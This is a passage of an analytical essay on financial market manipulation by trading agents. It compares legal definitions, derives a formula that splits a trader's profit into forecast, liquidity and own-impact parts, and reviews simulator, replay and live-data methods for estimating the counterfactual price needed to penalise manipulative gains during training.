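When ordinary Americans buy shares through an online broker, the order usually goes to a firm called an internalizer, which trades with the customer directly instead of sending the order to an exchange. In 2021, internalizers handled about 29% of American share trading. The internalizer promises a price slightly better than the best quote on any exchange. It can afford this because retail customers rarely have private information, while market makers on an exchange also trade with people who do. But this ties the internalizer's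 price to a quote that other people can change.

Suppose the best bid is $10.00, the best ask is $10.10, and the internalizer improves on these by a tenth of a cent. A trader who wants 1,000 shares first posts an offer on an exchange to sell 100 shares at $10.02. This becomes the best ask, so her broker's internalizer sells her the 1,000 shares at $10.019 instead of $10.099. She saves $80 and cancels her offer. If someone accepts it before she cancels, she sells 100 shares at three cents below the mid price, which costs her $3.

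In another version, the trader moves the quote with a small real trade on the exchange and then sends a bigger order to the internalizer. Either way, the gain comes at the internalizer's expense. Fox, Glosten and Guan don't think this is seriously unfair, and they think its indirect effects would probably make prices marginally more accurate. They still want to prohibit it because it harms liquidity and wastes resources as traders and internalizers try to outsmart each other. On their assessment, the two-harm test would allow it.

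The $80 is own-impact profit, even though the order that produced it never traded. A method that calculated price impact from completed trades alone would record only an ordinary purchase at a good price.

### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions give different results for the same conduct. The loss-based column below uses Ledgerwood and Carpenter's core definition, without the wider set of triggers.

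| Conduct | Residual test | Loss-based definition | Modellers' round-trip definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's insider buys an underpriced asset | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Mani buys 10,000 shares and resells them | Manipulation, if he had reason to expect the asymmetry | Not manipulation, because the trading pays for itself | Manipulation |
| A trader buys ten barrels to raise the payout on 100 | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, because the barrels alone lose money |
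| A trader lowers the best ask, buys from an internalizer and cancels | The offer is manipulation, the purchase isn't | Not manipulation, if nobody accepts the offer | Not manipulation, because there is no round trip |
| A trader lies about a company and trades on the lie | Outside the test, but a separate rule bans it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

The definitions also differ on the refinery that replaced its expiring oil contracts. Under Fox and colleagues' rule, its purchase would count as manipulation because of the timing alone, whereas Ledgerwood and Carpenter regard a hedge without extra financial leverage as legitimate. The loss-based definition seems better here because it accounts for the sizes of the two positions.

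The definitions also require different information. The round-trip definition requires a reliable estimate of how the price responds to buying and selling, and some assurance that the trader had no private information. The loss-based definition requires the prices the trader could have had elsewhere and every position that might have gained. The gain may belong to someone else, as prosecutors alleged in *United States v. Mulheren*, where the purchases lost $64,406 and two other men made almost $1.7 million. The residual test requires knowing what the trader expected and why. Fox and colleagues replace this with observable conduct, such as testing the market before trading. This is a problem for learning agents, because an agent that learns by trial and error in a live market tests it constantly, whether or not it ever learns to manipulate.

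Profits with more than one source are even harder to classify. Suppose one of Clark-Joseph's traders correctly predicts a wave of buying that would raise the price by ten cents without any help. The trader buys first, which adds another five cents, and sells at the top for a gain of fifteen cents a share before costs. Ten cents come from predicting other people's orders and five from moving the price. Fox and colleagues' test covers trading that is only partly manipulative, and they see nothing wrong with deterring trades made with both good and bad motives. That could be enough for a court, which only has to decide whether the trader broke the law. Training an agent to pursue only the ten cents requires knowing how much of the profit came from each source.

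## Can an agent's profit be split by source with a formula?

The trader who predicted a wave of buying gained fifteen cents a share. We know that ten of those cents came from prediction only because the example stated how the price would have moved without the trader. Given that price, a few lines of algebra divide any trading profit in the same way. The formula is derived here, not taken from a published paper, although economists who study market makers have long used a closely related one.

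### The identity

Let $x_t$ be the number of units the agent trades at time $t$, positive when it buys and negative when it sells. The trade price is $p_t = m_t + c_t$, where $m_t$ is the mid price and $c_t$ is the trade price minus the mid price. An agent that buys immediately pays the ask, so $c_t$ is half the spread. If the agent's resting order buys at the bid, $c_t$ is minus half the spread.

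Suppose the agent starts and finishes with no position, so its purchases and sales cancel out. Its profit is the money it received minus the money it paid:

$$\text{profit} = -\sum_t x_t p_t = -\sum_t x_t m_t - \sum_t x_t c_t$$

Now let $b_t$ be the price without the agent, meaning the path the mid price would have taken had the agent sent no orders. Writing $m_t$ as $b_t + (m_t - b_t)$ changes nothing, and neither does adding up the spread separately for resting and immediate orders. The result is

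$$\text{profit} = \underbrace{-\sum_t x_t b_t}_{\text{forecast profit}}\;\underbrace{-\sum_{\text{resting}} x_t c_t}_{\text{liquidity profit}}\;\underbrace{-\sum_t x_t (m_t-b_t)-\sum_{\text{immediate}} x_t c_t}_{\text{own-impact profit}}$$

Forecast profit is what the same trades would have earned if the agent had not affected the price. Liquidity profit is the spread the agent collected on its resting orders. Own-impact profit is what the agent gained or lost because its orders moved the mid price, minus the spread it paid to trade immediately.

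The three parts add up to the profit whatever the value of $b_t$, so checking the total can't reveal an error in $b_t$. Such an error only moves money between forecast profit and own-impact profit. Overestimating $b_t$ by 1 when the agent sells 10 units makes forecast profit 10 too high and own-impact profit 10 too low. The split is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of $b_t$, and obtaining that estimate is a separate problem.

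Fees are easy to include, since each belongs with the order that incurred it. If the agent still holds a position at the end, the formula needs one more term, the final position times the final mid price. This term splits into the position's value at $b_t$ and a part due to the agent's impact. Mani's $5,000 paper gain after ten days of buying was all own-impact profit, because the mid price would have stayed at $10.05 without him. By the time he had sold everything, he had gained $3,000 from changes in the mid price and paid $1,000 in spread, for a profit of $2,000.

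### Four round trips

In the following examples, the price starts at 100. Each unit the agent buys with an immediate order raises the price by 0.5, and each unit it sells lowers the price by 0.5. The agent trades in small pieces and pays no spread on immediate orders.

| What the agent does | Price without the agent | Forecast profit | Liquidity profit | Own-impact profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 10 before good news and sells 10 after it | 100, then 110 | +100 | 0 | −50 |
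| Buys 10, misleads followers into buying, and sells 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Buys 10 at 99.9 and sells 10 at 100.1 with resting orders | 100 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Buys 10 to lift a closing price, then sells 10, while holding 100 contracts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 on the trades, +500 on the contracts |

In the example with good news, buying 10 units moves the price from 100 to 105, so the agent pays 102.5 on average. The news then takes the price to 110, where it would have gone anyway. Selling 10 units moves it down to 105, so the agent receives 107.5 on average and makes 50. A trader with no effect on the price would have bought at 100 and sold at 110, making 100. The agent paid 25 more when buying and received 25 less when selling, so its own-impact profit is −50. The insider in Kyle's model shows the same pattern, with a forecast profit of $10,000 and an own-impact profit of −$5,000.

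The agent that misleads its followers makes the same trades at the same prices and earns the same 50, but this time there is no news. Other traders see the buying, assume that somebody knows something, and bid the price up from 105 to 110. Without the agent the price would have stayed at 100, so there was nothing to forecast. The agent bought its 10 units for 25 more than they would have cost at 100 and sold them for 75 more than they would have brought at 100. The difference of 50 is own-impact profit.

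The agent's trading records would be identical in these two cases. Only the price that would have occurred without the agent differs, so no formula based on the agent's trades alone can split its profit by source.

Even the right $b_t$ doesn't always separate manipulation from research. Suppose the agent bought because it correctly believed the asset was worth 110, its followers correctly inferred this from the buying, and it sold before any news came out. Its own-impact profit would again be +50, although Fox and colleagues wouldn't call it a manipulator. To distinguish this agent from the one that misled its followers, we also need to know the fundamental value.

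In the simplest example, the agent's resting orders buy 10 units at 0.1 below the mid price and sell them at 0.1 above it, so the agent earns 2 for supplying liquidity. Market makers usually do worse because some of their customers know more than they do. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, the market maker sells to five of every ten customers, and each buyer pays $1 more than the mid price of $6, for a total liquidity profit of $5. But one of the buyers is informed and takes a share worth $11, so the market maker's forecast profit is −$5 and it breaks even.

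### Contracts and cancelled orders

In the example with the closing price, buying 10 units lifts the close from 100 to 105. The agent buys at an average of 102.5 and sells at the same average as the price returns to 100, so it makes nothing on these trades. It also holds 100 contracts that it entered at 100 and that settle at the closing price, and it makes 500 on those.

The contracts need a term of their own. If the agent holds $h$ contracts entered at price $k$, which settle at $S$ instead of the price without the agent $b_S$, they earn

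$$h(S-k) = h(b_S-k) + h(S-b_S)$$

The part with $b_S - k$ is forecast profit, and the part with $S - b_S$ is own-impact profit. Here the forecast part is zero and the own-impact part is 100 × 5 = 500. If someone applies the identity only to the agent's trades in the asset, all three parts are zero and the accounts don't show the scheme.

The push would probably pay even if the price fell back before the agent could sell. Suppose the agent buys $N$ units and has to sell them all at 100. With a price impact of $a$ per unit, it loses $aN^2/2$ on the trades, but its $h$ contracts gain $ahN$. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the push and the loss grows with its square, so a small enough push is always profitable if the spread is negligible. Profit is highest when the agent buys as many units as it holds contracts. With 10 units and 100 contracts, the agent loses 25 and gains 500. An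 external interest matters so much for an agent that learns by trial and error because even its smallest experimental purchases just before a close can pay.

The formula also covers orders that never trade, because they can change the mid price at which other orders trade. An example is the trader who posted a small offer at $10.02 so that an internalizer would sell her 1,000 shares at $10.019. Her offer lowered the mid price from $10.05 to $10.01, which was worth $40 on 1,000 shares, and she paid $9 more than the new mid price, leaving an own-impact profit of +$31. Without the offer, she would have bought at $10.099 and her own-impact profit would have been −$49, so the offer saved her $80. Calculating $b_t$ by removing only her completed trades, and not the cancelled offer, would miss the offer's effect.

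### Published splits of traders' profits

The closest published formula to the identity is one that Menkveld (2010), in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, adapted from earlier work on market makers. He had trading records for Dutch shares on two exchanges, the established Euronext and a new rival called Chi-X. Each exchange gave its brokers anonymous codes, and the codes didn't match across exchanges. By pairing codes from the two exchanges, he found two whose positions mirrored each other. Both belonged to a single high-frequency trader that bought on one exchange, sold on the other, and usually finished the day with no position.

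Menkveld split this trader's profit into the spread it earned on resting orders, less the spread it paid on immediate orders, and what he calls the positioning profit. The positioning profit is the sum over time of the trader's inventory times the next change in the mid price. If the trader starts and ends with no inventory, this sum equals $-\sum x_t m_t$. In the terms used here, it is the forecast profit plus the own-impact profit, before subtracting the spread on immediate orders.

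Menkveld's formula distinguishes earning the spread from holding a position that gains value, using only trades and quotes. It doesn't distinguish the agent that foresaw the news from the agent that misled its followers, because both have a positioning profit of +50. Lejmi's basic reward for a learning market maker adds up the same two amounts and has the same limitation.

Menkveld designed the formula to answer a different question, whether high-frequency traders were modern market makers or made money by hitting other people's quotes before those people could update them. Either kind of trader might buy at one price and sell a little higher, but the market maker earns the spread on both trades and loses on its position, while the aggressive trader pays the spread twice and gains on its position. Over 200 trading days in 2007 and 2008, the trader he studied made about €0.88 per trade. It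 earned €1.55 on the spread after fees and lost €0.68 on its positions, and about four in five of its trades used resting orders. It was clearly a market maker, but it was only one firm, in a market that a new exchange was trying to enter. The journal version, *High frequency trading and the new market makers* (Menkveld, 2013), reports the same pattern.

The €0.68 may be only partly a negative forecast profit like the $5 that Glosten and Milgrom's market maker loses to an informed buyer. Menkveld also found that mid prices were lower when the trader held a long position and higher when it held a short one. He thinks a market maker that wants to get rid of shares would lower its quotes to attract buyers. If so, part of the €0.68 is the trader's cost of moving the price against itself, which the identity would count as own-impact profit. Measuring that part requires an estimate of where the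 quotes would have been without this trader.

Menkveld then split the positioning loss by how long the positions lasted. Positions of less than five seconds gained €0.45 per trade, while longer ones lost a total of €1.13 per trade. Hasbrouck and Sofianos (1993) had introduced this kind of split in *The Trades of Market Makers* for New York Stock Exchange specialists, who were responsible for making a market in particular shares. They found that most of the specialists' profit came from the short term, even though a specialist's inventory sometimes took a month or two to adjust.

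Splitting profit by horizon shows when a trader made money, but quite different activities can share a horizon. The suspected manipulators' pushes in the Bitcoin market lasted only seconds, and a market maker that turns over its inventory quickly profits over similar periods. A horizon split could therefore at most suggest where to look for manipulation.

Some economists have tried to split profit directly into information and market making. *Who makes market* does this for all the dealers in a well-developed market and finds that their excess returns came mainly from information. It also reports that the dealers' net buying was strongly positively correlated with price changes, whereas standard models predict that market makers buy when prices fall. It interprets this as evidence that the dealers were taking liquidity instead of providing it. That seems reasonable, but a dealer whose purchases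 pushed the price up would produce the same correlation. Without knowing what the price would have been if the dealers hadn't traded, one can't rule out that some of the profit labelled as information was own-impact profit.

Profit from information and profit from liquidity are hard to separate even in theory. *Order Routing and Market Quality* (Çetin and Danilova, 2022) modifies Kyle's model so that liquidity suppliers dislike risk. When noise traders sell heavily, the suppliers are reluctant to hold so many shares, and the insider takes some of them. The insider therefore profits both from private information and from sharing the suppliers' risk. Suppose that heavy selling drives a price from 100 to 98, and an agent buys 10 units with a market order and sells them when the price recovers. Ignoring its impact, the agent makes 20. It was supplying something like liquidity, but the identity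 counts all 20 as forecast profit, because the price would have dipped and recovered without the agent, and liquidity profit in the identity includes only the spread on resting orders.

This probably doesn't matter much to a builder who wants to prevent manipulation, since both activities are usually legitimate. Confusing profit from the agent's own price impact with other profit would be more serious.

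Kadan and Manela's estimate of the value of information covers the whole market, so it doesn't show what each trader earned or how. If manipulators took some of the noise traders' money, the method would count that money as a gain from information.

Their paper also shows why "the cost of price impact" needs a careful definition. It assumes that informed traders spread their orders out smoothly, which makes one common measure of their impact cost equal zero. The identity gives a nonzero cost. When an agent buys 10 units in tiny pieces, each piece barely affects its own price, but that price includes the effects of all the earlier pieces. The agent pays an average of 102.5 per unit for units that would otherwise have cost 100, so its own-impact profit on the purchase is −25 however finely it slices the order.

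### Who receives the money from a pushed settlement?

All of these splits concern the trader's gains. Dai and colleagues instead start from the losers and ask where their money went, using a model of contracts that settle on an asset's price.

In their worked example, the asset is worth either $1 more or $1 less than the contract's threshold, and the price starts at the threshold. A contract pays $1 if the closing price is above the threshold, and costs 50 cents. The model has three steps:

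1. Somebody buys a contract. It is usually an ordinary buyer, but occasionally a manipulator who knows nothing about the asset.
2. An order for the asset arrives, with a 30% chance of coming from an informed trader. A purchase takes the price to 30 cents above the threshold, and a sale takes it to 30 cents below.
3. One more order can arrive before the close. If the manipulator bought the contract, only she can trade at this point. Otherwise the order is like the one in the previous step.

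Suppose a sale arrives and then a purchase. Without any manipulators, the two orders would cancel out, the price would return to the threshold, and the contract would pay half the time. But the asset's market maker knows that the late purchase might come from a manipulator, so it raises the price less. With the example's parameters, Dai and colleagues' formulas give a price 2.6 cents below the threshold. Because the settlement price contains a little random noise, the contract still pays 37% of the time. The other sequences of orders end as before, so an ordinary buyer's overall chance of being paid falls from 50% to 47%, and the contract she bought for 50 cents is worth about 47 cents.

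The identity describes the manipulator's profit well. When the early order is a purchase, her contract will pay anyway, so she does nothing. When it is a sale, she buys a unit of the asset for about 27 cents more than it is worth on average, which raises her contract's chance of paying from zero to 37%. Averaged over both cases, this push adds 18.6 cents to the value of her contract and costs her 13.7 cents in the asset market. Her forecast profit is zero, because the contract cost 50 cents and would have paid half the time without a push. Her own-impact profit is therefore 4.9 cents per contract.

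According to the formulas, the manipulator does best when she is the buyer only 4% of the time, because buying more often would make the market maker discount late purchases even more. Averaged over all contract purchases, ordinary buyers lose about 2.8 cents. This loss splits exactly into 2.0 cents for the contract's market maker, 0.6 cents for the cost of the manipulator's pushes, and 0.2 cents for her profit.

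The contract's market maker receives most of the money because its ask can't be lower than its bid. On average, a contract it sells is worth slightly less than 50 cents, so competition ought to push its ask below 50. But buyers of the opposite side are in the same position, so competition would also push its bid above 50. The market maker therefore quotes 50 cents for both and keeps the difference between that price and what the contracts are worth.

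In this example the manipulator keeps only about 7% of what ordinary buyers lose, so her profit is a poor measure of the harm. Most of the loss comes from purchases in which she played no part, because ordinary buyers get a worse deal whenever the market maker suspects that a manipulator might be trading, even if none is. The price without the agent's orders in a particular window already reflects this suspicion, so the identity can't be used to attribute the loss to the agent. Measuring the loss would require comparing the market with one in which traders had no reason to expect manipulators.

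The profits and losses of Polymarket accounts don't match this division of the money very well. In the windows that Dai and colleagues classified as manipulated, the contract's market makers lost $0.6 million instead of earning extra profit, perhaps because they withdrew most of their quotes shortly before the close when the outcome was uncertain. Even in the model, market makers earn extra profit only if the number of ordinary trading rounds before the settlement step is odd.

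The $8.2 million that the suspected manipulators made in these windows also needs careful interpretation, because the method selects winners, some of whom may have been lucky. An account counted as a suspected manipulator only if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts made about $5,100 per manipulated window and only about $6 per window in all the others. That difference supports the classification, but selecting accounts by their profit in the manipulated windows would produce some difference anyway.

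More direct evidence comes from windows in which one side seemed almost certain to win. When Polymarket gave a side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, the other side won 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a large burst of trading on Binance pushed the price in its favor. A contract on the unlikely side was therefore worth about 34 cents in the windows with a burst. If normal windows show what would have happened without the burst, its price impact accounted for about 33 of those cents. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the bursts would have been reactions to real news.

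The $8.2 million covers only trades in the contracts, before fees. Even if every account were classified correctly, it would leave out whatever the manipulators lost by trading Bitcoin on Binance to push the price. In the worked example, the push costs nearly three quarters of what it adds to the value of the contract. An investigator who saw only the Binance trades would miss the profit on the contracts, and might see just a trader who kept losing small amounts of money shortly before the close.

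## What must be known to compute the split during training?

The agent that misled its followers drove the price from 100 to a peak of 110, and its entire profit of 50 was own-impact profit. The split is the same for an agent whose followers correctly infer from the same trades that the asset is worth 110.

These two agents did opposite things to the market, and it takes the fundamental value, $v$, to see the difference. In a round trip the agent's purchases and sales cancel out, so its profit is also

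$$\text{profit} = \sum_t x_t (v - p_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the quantity bought and $p_t$ the price paid. Each term measures how far below the fundamental value the agent bought, or how far above it the agent sold.

| | Asset worth 100 | Asset worth 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from buying 10 units at an average of 102.5 | −25 | +75 |
| Gain from selling 10 units at an average of 107.5 | +75 | −25 |
| Total profit | +50 | +50 |
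| Price error at the peak, with the agent | 10 | 0 |
| Price error at the same time, without the agent | 0 | 10 |

If the asset is worth 110, the agent gains at the expense of people who sold too cheaply, and the followers get a bargain. If it is worth 100, the followers pay for the agent's profit.

Knowing the fundamental value isn't enough either. A short seller who correctly thinks that an asset trading at 110 is worth 100 also gains 75 by selling 10 units at an average of 107.5, but the price was too high before she arrived. Telling her apart from the manipulator also requires knowing what the price would have been without the trader's orders.

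The last two rows of the table measure harm to price accuracy, which is part of Kyle and Viswanathan's test but is unrelated to the source of the profit. A builder who wants to avoid penalizing the agent that was right about the asset therefore needs more than the profit split. How hard it is to get the two missing numbers depends mostly on where the agent trains.

### Simulated markets

In a simulated market, the builder decides what the asset is worth and can rerun the market without the agent to find what the price would have been. If the simulated traders don't learn, this price doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the builder can compute it once for each session and reuse it throughout training.

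The two runs have to share random events. Suppose the price in a session typically wanders by 20 and the agent moves it by 5. The difference between two unrelated runs then has a standard deviation of about 28. Measuring the agent's average impact with a standard error a third as large as the impact would take nearly 300 pairs of runs, and the average wouldn't give the impact in any particular session. Starting both runs from the same random seed may not solve this, because if all the simulated traders draw random numbers from one sequence, a single extra order can shift every later draw. Giving each trader its own sequence is safer.

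*ABIDES* (2019), which describes a simulator of that name, shows how such an experiment works. It adds to a population of background traders one trader that buys once, at 10:00 on a simulated 30 September 2008. The price rises further when this trader buys more of the shares on offer, even though the background traders tend to push the price back towards its historical level.

The simulated traders' reactions are only as accurate as the builder's guesses about how people trade. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) calls such models notoriously hard to calibrate and questions their realism.

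One alternative is to learn the reactions from market data. A neural network can learn to predict the next message in a stock's order flow (a new order, a cancellation or a trade), much as a language model predicts the next word. The network can then simulate a market one message at a time, with an agent's orders included in its input. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five such networks on five American stocks in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*. They inserted 100 small market orders in one direction, spaced to make up about 10% of all market orders.

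The networks had learned to react to the orders, but too strongly. For AMD shares, the price impact was about four to seventeen times what studies of real markets have found. In real markets, the price also falls after the buying stops, losing about a third of the increase within one or two times as long as the buying lasted. None of the networks showed a credible decline on any stock. The few declines that appeared were in networks whose prices also drifted a long way when nobody inserted orders.

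Rerunning a learned simulator without the agent would still give a split of the agent's profit, but for a market that reacts several times too strongly. Such a simulator also has no fundamental value for the asset, because the network generates only messages, so a builder couldn't tell whether the agent had moved the price towards that value or away from it.

### Recorded data

Lejmi's simulator replays historical data, so the recorded orders came from people who never saw the agent. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) describes replaying historical data as by far the most common way to test a strategy.

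The price without the agent is therefore just the recorded price. But own-impact profit can then never be positive, since nobody reacts to the agent's orders in a way that could benefit it. An agent can't learn to mislead anyone in replay, and it can't learn to avoid misleading people either, because a penalty for gains from its own impact would always be zero. If the agent posted a huge order and canceled it a second later, the environment would treat this the same as posting nothing.

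Replay is a reasonable approximation if the agent's orders are too small to affect what other people do, but in that case there isn't much own-impact profit to measure.

A builder can add price impact back into replay with a rule. Nigmatulin and colleagues include some simple rules for comparison. In one, an order that uses up the orders resting at the best price shifts all later prices. In another, each order moves the price by one tick (the smallest possible price change), and a third of that movement gradually fades. The price without the agent is still the recorded price. On AMD, these rules produced impact much closer to that in real markets than the networks did.

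But the choice of rule also determines whether manipulation is profitable. If purchases and sales move the price equally, Mani's strategy loses money and no agent will discover it. If the builder makes them move the price by different amounts, the agent may well discover the strategy, but this only shows that the builder made it profitable.

In recorded data, the price some time later is a noisy substitute for the fundamental value, but at least the agent can't have influenced it.

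### Live trading

In a live market, real people react to the agent, but nobody can observe what the price would have been without it. Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, propose a way to reconstruct that price afterwards. Their model specifies how often new orders, cancellations and trades arrive, depending on how many shares are waiting in the order book. They try to determine which of the events observed with the trader present would also have happened without the trader.

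Suppose cancellations arrived at a rate of ten per second while the trader's orders were in the queue, and the model implies a rate of six without them. The method then keeps each observed cancellation with probability 0.6. If the rate would have been higher without the trader, the method keeps every observed event and adds more at random to make up the difference. It works forward through the session because each decision changes the queue and therefore the later rates. Repeating the procedure produces many possible histories without the trader, and applying a pricing formula to each gives a range of values for the trader's impact.

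This is much better than comparing the session with an unrelated simulated one, because all the histories share the events the trader didn't affect. But the reconstruction depends on the model. In the versions Leclère and colleagues work out, the trader's orders change the queues but don't cause other people to send more market orders. They say the model could allow this with more computation.

That is how the agent in the opening example misled its followers. If a method assumed the followers would have bought anyway, it would estimate that the price without the agent would have risen from 100 to 105 by the time the agent sold. It would then calculate a forecast profit of 50 and an own-impact profit of 0. The total would still be right, but all of the manipulative profit would be counted as legitimate.

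Leclère and colleagues also apply the method to S&P 500 futures on 29 May 2025. The data don't identify traders, so the researchers treated some of the recorded orders as the work of an invented trader. This shows that the method runs on real data, but it can't show that the reconstructed prices are right, since nobody knows what the market would have done.

A cruder approach is to switch the agent off at random times and compare prices when it is on and off. This needs no model of how other traders react, but it only measures the average impact, and the comparison is as noisy as one between unrelated simulated sessions. It also exposes a real market to an agent that may be learning to manipulate it.

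The fundamental value is harder to estimate in live trading than in replay because the later price may still reflect the agent's own impact. When the asset was worth 100, the price was still 105 after the agent had sold. If the followers haven't realised their mistake an hour later, a builder who uses the price then will conclude that the asset is worth 105. On that basis, the agent made 25 by buying below that value and 25 by selling above it, and it seems to have corrected a price that was 5 too low.

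Kadan and Manela's method for estimating informed traders' profit doesn't require knowing the fundamental value. But it gives a total for everyone who trades a stock, about $13,700 per day for the average American stock, which isn't enough to work out a single agent's share. It also assumes smooth trading, whereas a learning agent may trade in bursts.

### Profit from other people's inferences

Own-impact profit combines two effects. The agent's trades use up resting orders, and other traders draw conclusions from its activity. Only the second effect involves misleading anyone. A simulator can separate the two if some of its traders read the order book and others ignore it.

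Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) built such a market in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. It has one asset, whose fundamental value fluctuates around 100,000, and either 28 or 65 traders. Each time a trader arrives to trade, it receives an inaccurate estimate of that value. Some traders, called zero intelligence, set their prices using only these estimates, their own reasons for wanting the asset and a random margin. The others, called heuristic belief learning traders, also look at which recent orders succeeded or failed and choose the price with the highest expected gain. Genuine traders order one unit at a time.

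A spoofer then posts an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, and moves it whenever the best bid changes. For comparison, each side of the book usually holds about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger. The researchers assume the spoofer reacts instantly, so its order never trades.

They ran each market 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without it. In each pair of runs, the other traders arrived at the same times, followed the same strategies, received the same estimates and had the same private reasons to trade, so any difference was due to the spoof order. Prices rose in every market where some traders read the book, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65. On average, the traders who read the book lost a total of 184 in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. The traders who ignored it gained 19 and 40, because they could sell to traders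 who were overpaying.

To find out whether spoofing is profitable, Wang and colleagues added a trader that buys one unit at a price below 100,000, waits 1,000 time steps and sells it at a price above 100,000. In some runs the trader also spoofs while it waits.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Average profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |
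| Difference | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The strategy makes money without spoofing because the fundamental value tends to return to 100,000, so buying low and waiting usually works. Spoofing adds about 2% to the profit in the smaller markets and 9% in the larger ones. The increases are statistically significant, but a builder looking only at total profit would hardly notice them. An agent that learns from profit might also take a long time to learn from them, since profits vary a lot from session to session.

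The difference of about 4 leaves out part of the trader's own-impact profit, because its two genuine trades occur in both kinds of run and their impact cancels out. Rerunning the market without any of the trader's orders would measure all of that profit, while removing only the spoof orders measures what spoofing added.

Comparing the agent's profits with and without traders who read the book does not isolate the profit from inference, because replacing those traders with ones who ignore the book changes more than the inferences. Wang and colleagues found that prices were generally closer to the fundamental value, and traders gained more from trading, when some traders read the book. So the agent would earn a different profit in a market without them even if it never misled anyone.

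A cleaner way is to keep the traders who read the book but hide the agent's orders from them. Nigmatulin and colleagues did this with their neural networks. In their blind runs, the inserted orders traded as usual but were left out of the network's input, so the network generated other traders' orders as if the inserted ones didn't exist. The price moved at least three times as far in the ordinary runs as in the blind runs for all 25 combinations of network and stock, and over ten times as far in 16 of them. So most of the price impact in these simulators comes from reactions to the orders. The proportion is probably lower in real markets, because the networks overreact strongly.

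In a blind run of the opening example, the agent's buying would mechanically raise the price from 100 to 105. The followers would notice nothing, the agent's selling would return the price to 100, and the agent would make no profit. All 50 in the ordinary run therefore came from what the followers inferred. The agent that bought before good news would make its 50 in either run. But the blind run gives the same result whether the followers were right or wrong about the asset, so it can't replace the fundamental value.

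### Estimating the gain from a spoof order

A builder can't hide orders from real traders, but can estimate how much a particular order would move the price. Fabre and Challet (2025) did this in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* by training a small neural network on a million orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how the mid price would move in the next second. The network uses the spread and the recent orders on each side of the book, giving more weight to orders that are larger, newer and closer to the current price.

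They then considered a trader who wants to sell $100 of Bitcoin at the best ask. For every large buy order, they calculated this trader's expected cost twice, first with the large order removed from the network's input and then as if the trader had posted it as a spoof. A spoof makes the genuine sale more likely to succeed, but the trader loses money if somebody accepts the spoof order. They flagged an order if the expected gain was greater than the expected loss, and did the same for sell orders with the roles reversed. Of the 88 million orders that arrived over four days, 8.6 million were worth at least $4,500. The test flagged about 31% of these large orders.

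This doesn't mean that 31% of large orders were spoofs. Fabre and Challet couldn't check whether the person who posted a large buy order was also trying to sell, because the data don't identify traders. The $100 sale is hypothetical. An investor who wanted to buy a lot of Bitcoin slightly below the market price could have posted the same order.

The 31% also depends on their assumptions. The gain from spoofing is proportional to the size of the genuine order, but the risk on the spoof order isn't, so if they had assumed a genuine order of $1,000, they would have flagged at least as many orders. They also assume that orders trade completely or not at all, that the trader closes any remaining position after one second, and that fees are at a particular level.

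Flagged orders were bigger than other large orders and further from the best price, and the average price movement in the following second was three times as large. Many came in bursts with identical round sizes, which suggests a single sender. Fabre and Challet think these differences support their method. The bursts are some evidence, although market makers also post at several prices at once. The price movements are weaker evidence, because the network selected these orders partly by predicting that the price would move.

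Using such a network to estimate the price without the agent has a more general problem. The network learned that large buy orders tend to precede price rises, but this may be partly because people place them when they have good news. Removing the order from the input would then remove the effect of the news too, so the estimate of the order's impact would include both. This would overstate the own-impact profit of an agent trading on real information. It is also unclear how current the network was, since the paper dates the network's training data to December 2022 and the flagged orders to December 2024.

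The method's main advantage for training is speed. It takes less than 100 microseconds per order, so it can run after every action an agent takes.

### Luck, joint causes and adaptation

Even if we knew exactly what the price would have been without the agent, forecast profit would still include luck. If an agent with no information buys 10 units and the price happens to rise by 10, its forecast profit is 100. If the price had fallen by 10, it would have been −100. The luck averages out eventually, but after 100 such sessions the average forecast profit would still typically be about 10 away from zero.

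Forecast profit also includes gains from predicting other people's orders. Suppose an index fund has to buy at the close, which will push a price from 100 to 103 for a few minutes. An agent that buys 10 units beforehand and sells them to the fund at 103 makes a forecast profit of 30, ignoring its own impact, without knowing anything about the asset's value. This is ordinary speculation if the agent predicted the fund's order from public information. If the fund's own broker runs the agent, it is front-running, which Kyle and Viswanathan think should be illegal, although they don't call it manipulation. The trades, the price without the agent and the fundamental value are the same in both cases.

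Another problem is that when several causes move a price together, their separate impacts may not add up to the total change. Suppose good news alone would raise a price from 100 to 105, and so would an agent's buying alone. Together they raise it to 110, which triggers automatic buy orders waiting at 108, and these push it to 116. Without the agent the price would have been 105, so the agent's impact is 11. By the same reasoning the impact of the news is also 11, and the two add up to 22, although the price rose by only 16.

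The identity removes the agent's orders and leaves everything else in place, so it attributes the extra 6 to the agent. Removing the news first and then the agent would give the agent only 5. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all orders and gives 8 to each cause. But it requires running the market once for every combination of causes, or 4 runs for two causes and 1,024 for ten. The choice matters most if the second cause is another trading agent, since attributing the same 6 to both would penalise them for more movement than occurred.

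Other traders also change their strategies in response to the agent. Wang and colleagues studied this by letting traders choose among eleven strategies, four of which read the order book. They looked for combinations in which no trader would gain by switching. With a spoofer present, fewer traders read the book, but some still did in most markets. Spoofing usually reduced the traders' total gains even after they had adapted. In two of the nine kinds of market with 28 traders, nobody read the book even without a spoofer, so a spoofer would have had no one to mislead.

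"The price without the agent" could mean the price if the agent had stayed away today and everyone else had used their current strategies, which a paired run measures. It could also mean the price if the agent had never existed and the others had never learned to distrust the order book. If the other agents learn alongside this one during training, even the first price changes as they do, so the builder has to keep recomputing it with their latest versions. Measuring the second price would require training a separate population that never meets the agent. Two populations can learn different habits by chance, so the difference between their prices wouldn't be entirely due to the agent.

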